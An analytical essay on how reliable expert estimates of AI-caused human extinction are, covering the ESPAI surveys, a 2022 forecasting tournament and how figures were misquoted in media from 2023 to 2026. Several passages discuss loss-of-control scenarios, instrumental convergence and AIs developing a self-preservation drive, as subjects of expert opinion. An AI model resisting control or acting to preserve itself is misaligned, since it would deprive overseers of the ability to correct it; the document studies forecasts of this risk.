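In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance. The two groups had months to persuade each other and mostly failed. One argument for trusting the AI experts' estimate is that they know the technology. Its strength depends on how much of the question is about technology, and on how accurate researchers have been when their predictions could be checked.

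### What an estimate of extinction requires

Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses about AI, since they know the systems and have watched them develop. This is reasonable up to a point, because people who train models have seen them behave in ways nobody intended and know how hard it can be to find out why.

But knowing how to build a system is different from predicting what it will do to the world. For AI to cause extinction, someone has to build a sufficiently capable system, and either its developers have to lose control of it or someone has to turn it against people. Governments and companies have to fail to contain it, and the damage has to be so complete that no group of survivors recovers. Machine learning researchers know a good deal about building such systems and something about controlling them, but the other steps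 depend on politics, security and biology.

Suppose a researcher puts these four steps at 80, 30, 50 and 40 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying them gives an extinction risk of 4.8 per cent. Suppose also that she is exactly right about the first two steps, the ones she knows. If the true figures for the other two are 10 and 8 per cent, the real risk is 0.19 per cent, a twenty-fifth of her estimate. If the other two are certain, the real risk is 24 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how little her technical knowledge would narrow the range.

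Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, thinks most of the worried employees at the leading AI companies know very little about the fields from which they expect the extinction event to come, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

Grace and colleagues, who organise the ESPAI, are more cautious about its respondents' forecasts than some people who quote them. They write that there are no established methods for making such forecasts well, and that subject-matter experts have forecast poorly in other fields. They see signs of the same problem in their own data, where answers to many questions differ so widely that only a few respondents can be close to the truth, and seemingly unimportant changes in wording affected the results. They recommend combining the survey with other evidence, such as trends in AI progress, economic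 models and the views of professional forecasters.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is about as expert as anyone in the field. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a BBC interview in which he called a 10 per cent chance of doom "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

### The record on dates

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but people have been predicting the arrival of human-level AI for decades. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared such predictions and reported that experts and non-experts had made similar ones. This suggests that the experts' knowledge of the field made little difference to the dates they gave, though those dates could still be right.

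The ESPAI's questions about narrower tasks allow a more detailed test. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They did not expect AI to be able to produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem until around 2050, which is 20 years later than their forecast for writing a bestselling novel, as Grace and colleagues note.

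According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, along with many others, in October 2026. He wrote within days of the release, too soon for outside mathematicians to have checked everything. If most of the proofs hold up, the forecast of an even chance of publishable theorems by 2050 was probably more than twenty years too late. But an even chance by 2050 allows for an early arrival, so one such surprise doesn't show that the respondents were bad forecasters in general.

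The forecasts have not always erred or moved in the same direction. Respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts compared with its 2016 survey. Part of this shift may be an artefact of the method. AI Impacts kept old tasks on the list even if it might consider them already achieved, and the curves it fits to the answers begin at the time of the survey, so a task that AI could already do still gets a future date.

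A recent forecast about a single benchmark is easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the longest software tasks, in hours of human expert work, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

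On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median would be right only if progress almost stopped for more than seven months, so they very probably underestimated it. The superforecasters and the public made much the same mistake, so neither technical knowledge nor forecasting skill helped much with a question about the next eight months.

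### From wrong dates to wrong risks

Researchers who underestimate AI's progress do not necessarily underestimate its danger. The ESPAI's long-run question tells respondents to assume that HLMI exists, so their answers need not depend on when they expect it to arrive. Timing can affect answers to the direct extinction questions, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within a century and would then carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If she sees no other danger from AI, her answer to the 100-year question is 6 per cent. If she learns that HLMI is certain to arrive in that time, she should raise her answer to 10 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million disagrees with her about something other than when HLMI will arrive.

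Faster progress could also change the risk itself, either by leaving less time for safety research or by showing that capable systems are easier to control than people had feared.

Superforecasters also show that a person can expect rapid AI progress but little danger. In the institute's 2026 survey, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Yet in 2022 superforecasters had given AI a far smaller chance of causing extinction than AI experts did. The two exercises were four years apart and the participants were not all the same, but how fast a person expects AI to progress is a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is.

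Researchers' poor record of predicting dates weakens the argument from expertise. If knowing the field did not help them much with a question about the field, it is unlikely to help them more with the politics and biology of the next hundred years. But the record does not show whether their estimates of the risk are too high or too low.

### What the 2022 tournament shows

The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers and recording how much the median changed.

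| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% | close to 0 up to 1% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% | – |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% | 0.25–12% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% | – |

The figures in the last column come from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who publish the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call the tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, but think policymakers should not rely on its numbers.

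The AI experts' median of 3 per cent is about eight times the superforecasters', though the intervals are so wide that the ratio could easily be much smaller or larger. The AI experts disagreed with each other by more than that, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.25 to 12 per cent, a factor of 48. At least a quarter of them gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster, so 3 per cent alone is a poor summary of their views.

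Participants could earn money by persuading others, but the tournament's organisers reported that few of them changed their minds. This counts against the argument from expertise, because if the AI experts had decisive technical knowledge, they should have been able to convey some of it in several months of debate. In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

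The gap does not show that the superforecasters were right. Their methods have worked well in areas such as geopolitics, where forecasters have useful evidence and find out how they did. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks they are probably closer to the truth about AI, but she attributes the spread of estimates to the fact that "we are clueless" (*If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, The Irish Times, 2026). The public's answers in the "1 in X" format suggest that superforecasters may also give smaller numbers partly because they are used to thinking about rare events.

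The experts on nuclear and biological risks know some of the fields that AI researchers are said to know too little about, and their median of 2 per cent was close to the AI experts' 3. Ignorance of biology is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the AI experts' figure was so much higher than the superforecasters'. However, a biologist who spends months in a tournament on existential risk may take such risks more seriously than most biologists do.

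These figures are not directly comparable with the ESPAI's 5 or 10 per cent, because the tournament question was about extinction alone and had a deadline of 2100.

### How many researchers know the argument

Field wanted to find out how familiar AI experts are with the ideas behind the worry about extinction. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. He also approached about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship he was on when he ran the study. About 10 per cent replied. Two thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

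Field asked respondents about "instrumental convergence", the idea, central to Stuart Russell's argument, that systems with very different goals would all tend to keep themselves running. He writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but in his results section this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37 per cent must have known the term. Some of the others may have known the idea by another name, since 51 per cent of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation.

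People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Familiarity was even more weakly correlated, at 0.09, with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not having encountered the arguments, but the way he recruited participants makes it hard to rule out that worried people read more about the subject. The safety researchers in his sample had chosen to work on these risks and knew the vocabulary. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Ten such people in a sample of 111 could account for much of a weak correlation between familiarity and concern.

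He also ran an experiment relevant to his explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random: a passage by Russell, two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to establish an effect. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also read only a short passage, which is a weak substitute for knowing the literature.

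Field's results make it hard to decide which experts' opinions should count as evidence. Typical conference authors were not selected for being worried about AI, but many have never studied the arguments about extinction risk that they are asked to judge. AI safety researchers have studied those arguments, but often because they were already worried.

### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor would not rely on any of these groups to estimate the chance of extinction. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A car insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*, and choosing a somewhat different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction caused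 by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

When forecasters have no past cases, they can sometimes calculate a probability from theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory predicts how future AI systems and the governments that regulate them will behave. Forecasters of AI extinction risk therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

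Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not solve the problem, because exaggerating very small risks barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet their forecasts would differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there the second forecaster's score would usually be only slightly worse. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

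These totals are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. No person will ever answer that many, so the conclusion still holds. ESPAI respondents have no track record of this kind, since they answer anonymously and nobody scores them individually.

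Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that combining many guesses helps. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. If people's errors are independent, the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so averaging the 2,704 answers to the long-run question in 2023 would make it about 52 times smaller than one person's. But averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect such an error, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and then work among others who think the same. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

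Narayanan and Kapoor call presenting researchers' combined numbers, as surveys like the ESPAI do, "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers". When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. They also said that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and their objection is to numbers for extinction. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on the same expert panel that underestimated METR's results.

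Forecasting smaller disasters first may help in judging the chance of extinction. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chances of disasters caused by AI. These range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts of the smaller disasters and may learn something from them about the larger risks, much as scientists do with asteroids. Unlike small asteroid strikes, however, a run of small AI disasters could make a large one less likely, because companies and governments respond to accidents.

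### Whether policy can do without a guess

Katja Grace defends the surveys by arguing that any policy already rests on a guess about benefits and harms. Her argument also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Like extinction from AI, an alien invasion has no reference class, so governments must be relying on a judgement that one is very unlikely.

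Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. In a comment on the original essay in the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He agreed that policies should have to help if the risk is low, but asked why they should not also have to help if it is high.

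This is a good reply to their confidence about restrictions. It does not answer their democratic argument that a state should be able to explain to its citizens why it is limiting their freedom, and that "researchers guessed 5 per cent" is a weak explanation. But that argument is about who has to give reasons, and it does not show that the risk is small.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends a way of planning that requires less precise estimates of probability. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. They still have to judge which scenarios are plausible, but that judgement is much easier to defend than a choice between 1 and 10 per cent.

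A single probability also does not show whether a particular policy would help. One reader of the July 2024 essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone were sure engineers would deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection would still be a terrible idea. The ESPAI's direct questions do not specify what precautions to assume, so one respondent may write 1 per cent because she thinks AI is harmless, and another because he thinks it is very dangerous but expects governments to act in time.

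### Which claim needs an expert

The supporters' more modest claim, that some AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, can be true even if those researchers estimate the risk poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this use of the estimates. They write "so be it" if the estimates merely signal that a group of experts considers the risk significant, although they doubt that numbers are helpful even for that.

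Researchers' experience of how AI systems fail is probably enough to support Grace's call to investigate the danger. Some people support investigation without estimating the chance of extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety. He is not an expert on the subject, and he was less worried than the institute's founder. He joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and the stakes were so high that he wanted as many people as possible to think about it.

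The strong version of the argument, which treats the median survey answer as the actual risk, depends on researchers being able to estimate the chance of extinction, and there is no good evidence that they can. Using the superforecasters' estimate instead would not settle the policy question. Their 0.38 per cent would still mean about 30 million expected deaths, and it rests on the same kind of unverifiable judgement as the AI researchers' figure.

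## How the results were quoted

In early 2023, the technology critic Tristan Harris told an audience that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. His figure came from 162 people who answered one question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Versions of the claim soon appeared in the New York Times and TIME, each omitting different details. Sceptics have also picked the figures that suited them. By September 2026, estimates from people inside the AI companies were dominating the news, and "10 per cent" could refer to several different dangers.

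### From 162 answers to "half of AI researchers"

AI Impacts reports that 48 per cent of respondents to the long-run question in the 2022 survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, and 25 per cent gave it a zero per cent chance. The median was 5 per cent on both this question and the general extinction question. Only the loss-of-control question had a median of 10 per cent, and Harris used that result.

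Harris presented the survey result with Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, in a talk before the launch of GPT-4. Near the start, they asked listeners if they would board a plane when half the engineers who made it saw a 10 per cent chance of everyone on board dying. Harris kept the cause given in the survey question, human inability to control AI. But he left out disempowerment, spoke of "AI researchers" rather than only those who had answered, and did not mention the lower medians on the other two questions.

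The figure also had little to do with the rest of the talk, which was about how fast companies were releasing language models. Raskin soon described a scenario in which an AI improves itself beyond human control, but he and Harris said they had not come to talk about that, although they considered it a real concern. The survey's respondents had estimated the danger from future advanced AI, in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Even if quoted accurately, their estimates would have been weak evidence about the products that worried Harris and Raskin.

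The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the web page for a recording of the talk, lists the claim as its first "major takeaway". On 24 March, the day the page came out, the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), an essay by the two speakers, Harris and Raskin, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They opened with the plane analogy again, but were more careful than the talk had been, restoring the mention of disempowerment, in brackets, and writing "half of those surveyed".

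Harari and colleagues described the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". That figure counts the 738 people who answered any part of the survey, more than four times as many as answered the loss-of-control question. AI Impacts had invited them because they had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, regardless of who employed them. Harari and colleagues also changed the cause from loss of control to "future A.I. systems". That is close to the wording of the general question, for which the median was 5 per cent, so fewer than half of those who answered it can have given 10 per cent or more.

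The South African outlet Stuff also repeated the essay's sentence, including the figure of 700, in *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (April 2023). In a television interview transcribed in the forum post *Video Link*, the presenter Lester Holt said that "nearly half" of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance. He may have meant the 48 per cent from the long-run question.

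A month after the essay, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had co-signed the 2014 newspaper warning with Stuart Russell, wrote in TIME that "half of AI researchers give AI at least 10% chance of causing human extinction" (Tegmark 2023, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*). He left out disempowerment and loss of control, and later in the article he described the group as "half of all AI researchers". Futurism then quoted his sentence in full. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, an article about Harris and Raskin's talk, quoted Harris's 10 per cent in the text but not in the headline.

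| Version | Whose view | Probability | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2022 | Half of the 162 people who answered the question | At least 10% | Human inability to control advanced AI | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Harris and Raskin's talk | Half of AI researchers | At least 10% | Human inability to control AI | Extinction |
| Harari and colleagues, 24 March 2023 | Half of "over 700" academics and researchers | At least 10% | Future AI systems | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
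| Tegmark, 25 April 2023 | Half of all AI researchers | At least 10% | AI | Extinction |
| BroBible's headline | Half of AI researchers | None given | AI | Extinction |

Read literally, BroBible's headline understates the result, though it sounds the most alarming. If "could cause" means any chance above zero, it describes the answers of three quarters of respondents to the long-run question, since only a quarter answered zero.

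Tegmark linked to AI Impacts' page, as did Harari and colleagues, so readers could check the claim. The two direct questions appeared there under the headings "Extinction from AI" and "Extinction from human failure to control AI". The full wording, which includes disempowerment, was just below, but in the headings the organisers had shortened it to "extinction", as did the people who quoted them.

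Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing in Techdirt, counted three uses of the figure in the talk and called it a "FALSE claim". "False" is too strong. The claim was roughly right about the respondents but unproven about AI researchers as a whole, because most of those invited had not answered and their views were unknown. It would have been safer for Harris to say that almost half of the 559 people who answered the long-run question gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at everything.

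That sentence would have stayed accurate as a report on the 2022 survey, but it no longer described the latest one after October 2023, when AI Impacts repeated the question and the share fell to 38 per cent.

### The plane and the asteroid

Tegmark asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. His comparison and the one with the plane both make the survey figure seem more reliable than it is. "Half the engineers who built it" suggests that somebody asked all of them. Astronomers tracking an asteroid also work from the same observations and physics, so their estimates should converge as they collect more data, whereas AI researchers have no such common method.

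Sundin, who also miscalculated the question's response rate as 4 per cent, objected to the plane comparison for another reason. He wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to build superintelligent AI, so there was no plane, or even a blueprint for one. He thought asking AI researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. This is a good argument against trusting the researchers' estimate, but it is no reason to think the technology is safe, because the Wright brothers could not have certified a jumbo jet as safe either.

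### Several true headlines from one survey

The 2023 survey supports an even wider range of headlines. Every headline in the next table is accurate if "researchers" means the people who answered the question.

| Possible headline | Figure behind it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Typical researcher sees a 1-in-20 chance of AI catastrophe | Median of 5% | General |
| Researchers put the risk at 16 per cent on average | Mean of 16.2% | General |
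| Researchers put the risk at 9 per cent on average | Mean of 9% | Long-run |
| Half of researchers see at least a 1-in-10 chance | 51% gave 10% or more | Loss of control |
| Most researchers see less than a 1-in-10 chance | 62% gave under 10% | Long-run |
| Two thirds of researchers think good outcomes likelier than bad | 68% | Long-run |

The right figure depends on what the writer wants to know. The median describes the typical respondent. The mean is useful for calculating expected deaths, but it rises with each person who writes 50 per cent to express complete uncertainty. A share such as "38 per cent gave at least 10 per cent" shows how many people are worried, but it depends on the threshold the writer chooses. On the long-run question in 2022, 48 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, but by Sundin's count only 9 per cent gave at least 50 per cent.

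Several reporters confused the median and the mean when the results came out in January 2024. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) included a joke expressing relief that experts gave "only" an "average estimate of 5%". The median was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer as the researchers' shared view. Its first sentence also describes AI becoming "uncontrollable" before wiping out humanity, but the median answer to the question about loss of control was 10 per cent. Gizmodo reported that about half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance. But 48 per cent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, so the share who gave it any chance was probably higher. The errors in this article made the researchers sound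 less worried than they were.

The headline of Felton (2024), *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, is vaguer, and the data easily support it, since at least 64 per cent of respondents saw some chance of an extremely bad outcome. The line beneath it, "Overall, they put the odds at around five percent", again presents the median as a shared opinion.

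The organisers were not consistent either. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues give the shares of respondents who thought the chance was "at least" 10 per cent, but in the results section they write "greater than 10%" for the direct questions. AI Impacts also wrote "over 10%" in an announcement reproduced by DailyAI. The difference is large when people answer in round numbers. Of the ten invented answers used earlier to illustrate the median (0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 50), four are at least 10 but only two are greater than 10.

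### What sceptics left out

Someone who wants to play down the danger can quote the 68 per cent of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and omit that nearly half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. A good outcome can be more likely than a bad one while the risk is still unacceptably high.

Sundin did something similar with the 2022 results while criticising Harris for choosing the question with the highest median. He writes in the summary of his article that on another question "twice as many believed in a good outcome than a bad one". He had counted 110 people who gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50 per cent chance, and 50 who gave an extremely bad one at least that chance. Together these groups are at most 29 per cent of the people who answered. His comparison leaves out the rest, who gave each extreme less than a 50 per cent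 chance.

Sundin also offered a mock headline, "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!", to show how easy it is to spin the data. The 50 per cent is the sum of the average probability of an extremely good outcome, 24 per cent, and the 26 per cent for "on balance good", which falls well short of paradise. He advised readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many, for both dangers and opportunities.

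Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, also dismisses the result, by stressing how much the respondents disagree. He points out that in the 2024 survey a quarter of them gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 1 per cent or less, the median was 10 per cent, and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything" and asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers.

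He is right that nobody should quote 10 per cent as a consensus. But in the same figures, about three quarters of respondents put the chance at 1 per cent or more, which is substantial agreement for an outcome this bad. One of Hanania's readers replied that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for much the same policy, because one would want to reduce either by several orders of magnitude.

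### More careful uses

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quoted the 2016 survey in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He wrote that half the respondents gave at least a 5 per cent probability to a long-term impact that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". He kept the word "respondents", the threshold and the exact outcome, including the "e.g.". He also gave results on safety research and on Russell's argument. Bostrom had been similarly cautious when he quoted the Oxford poll in *Superintelligence*.

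Ord was less careful when he then asked in how many other fields the "typical leading researcher" would see a one-in-twenty chance that the field's ultimate goal would turn out extremely bad. The survey had gone to everyone with a paper at either of two conferences, not only to leading researchers, and 79 per cent of the recipients had not answered.

Kelsey Piper, who covered the 2023 survey for Vox, reported that AI Impacts had asked different respondents different versions of the extinction question, and that the answers stayed between 5 and 10 per cent. This is true of the medians, and few other reporters explained the design. She also argued that three rounds with such similar results made it hard to believe the first was a fluke. Repetition does make chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't remove a bias that every round shares, such as a tendency for unworried researchers to ignore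 the emailed invitation.

Piper found it hard to imagine that by 2023 many respondents were answering a question they had never considered. Enough respondents said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines for Grace to analyse that group's answers separately.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace writes that the median respondent, out of thousands, sees a chance of 5 per cent or more of "extinction or similar". Including "or similar" avoids the most common error, which is to quote the figure as the chance of extinction alone. In the journal article, however, Grace and colleagues conclude that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community", which extends the result beyond the people who answered.

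### One number, several dangers in September 2026

AI Impacts published its 2024 survey results in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. He also wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

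The headline of McGreevy's (2026) Fox Business report, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, at least made clear that this was one researcher's estimate. Financial Express was even more careful in *'AI could kill all humans'*, reporting that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

The number changed elsewhere too, much as Harris's had in 2023. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger alone and says it covers the next ten years. The summary at the top attributes it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which removes more than half of the time. The article does not use a survey, although readers might expect one to answer the question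 in its headline.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) again dropped the distinction between losing control and extinction. It quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Axios reported that he also wrote that "most people could die" if this happened, which would still not be extinction. A second Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), explained that some people who give a probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

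NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gave the same figure, 10 per cent, for two very different outcomes. It referred to surveys of AI researchers without naming any, then reported that Geoffrey Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance" of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade. In the BBC interview, which International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes at more length, Hinton had only agreed that the figure was not unreasonable. NDTV's second 10 per cent came from a panel of more than 270 experts assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and was for a far smaller disaster.

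| Who gave the figure | Figure | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,489 respondents to the 2024 ESPAI | Median of 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None, or 100 years in one version |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative's panel | 10% | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards |

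A reader who saw all four in one week might mistake them for independent confirmation of a single estimate. Hubinger's claim is much more alarming than the survey's median, because he gives a similar probability to a worse outcome in far less time. The ESPAI respondents expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence only by 2042, so many of them would presumably give a lower figure for extinction by 2036. No version of the ESPAI's extinction question has a deadline shorter than 100 years, so the survey can't be used to confirm or refute what Coxon wrote about the end of the decade.

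### Testimony from inside the companies

Later that month, the non-profit organisation Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss. A Google DeepMind researcher put it at 10 per cent or more and called that an absurdly high number. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of what she said because the company pays her.

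Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 by then. It acknowledges on its website that the group is not representative, because its staff approached people through their own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. Smartmania reported these warnings and cited the 2024 ESPAI as a broader sample, noting that only about a tenth of the people invited had replied. The article confused one question with three, but it distinguished the interviews from the survey better than most coverage did.

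The interviews add to the survey because they come from the leading companies, whose researchers the ESPAI probably under-represents, and because people can explain in them how they think a disaster would happen, which a percentage doesn't show. But interviews with twelve people chosen in this way can show only that some insiders are very worried, not what share of their colleagues agree, even when combined with a survey median from other people.

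Campaigners often combine survey results with comments from prominent scientists. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does this. In the comment it quotes, from 2024, Hinton put the risk at "more than 50 percent", whereas Axios gives his estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton has given several figures, so people can make him sound more or less alarmed without misquoting him. The ESPAI can be quoted selectively in the same way, but with a survey, anyone can at least look up the results that a campaigner left out.

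In the 2016 survey, ordinary conference authors gave an extremely bad outcome from AI a median probability of 5 per cent, and nearly half of them wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Yet in November 2026, in the latest use of a survey in this debate, Sandle presented Cybernews's poll of 103 researchers as a sign that unease about the pace of AI was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", which suggests a recent change.

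### Quoting the 2023 result accurately

Sundin feared that the "half of AI researchers" claim was becoming a factoid, but he gave no evidence of its effect on readers. Field's experiment measured changes in concern, but it used passages of argument instead of survey figures, and its participants were AI experts. To find out whether researchers' estimates influence the public, someone could randomly divide 4,000 people into four equal groups. One group would read nothing, one would read Tegmark's sentence, one the 68 per cent result on its own, and one a full account of the 2023 survey. Everyone would then estimate the risk and say whether they support regulation. With groups of this size, the experiment would probably detect a difference in support of 6 percentage points or more. It would also show whether the details left out of the shorter versions matter to readers, or whether people remember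 only that some experts are worried.

An accurate headline can still be short: "Half of AI researchers in survey see at least a 5% chance of extinction or similar". The article beneath it needs one longer sentence:

AI Impacts contacted 18,459 researchers for a 2023 survey, and 15 per cent answered. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5 per cent, and 47 per cent of them gave 10 per cent or more.
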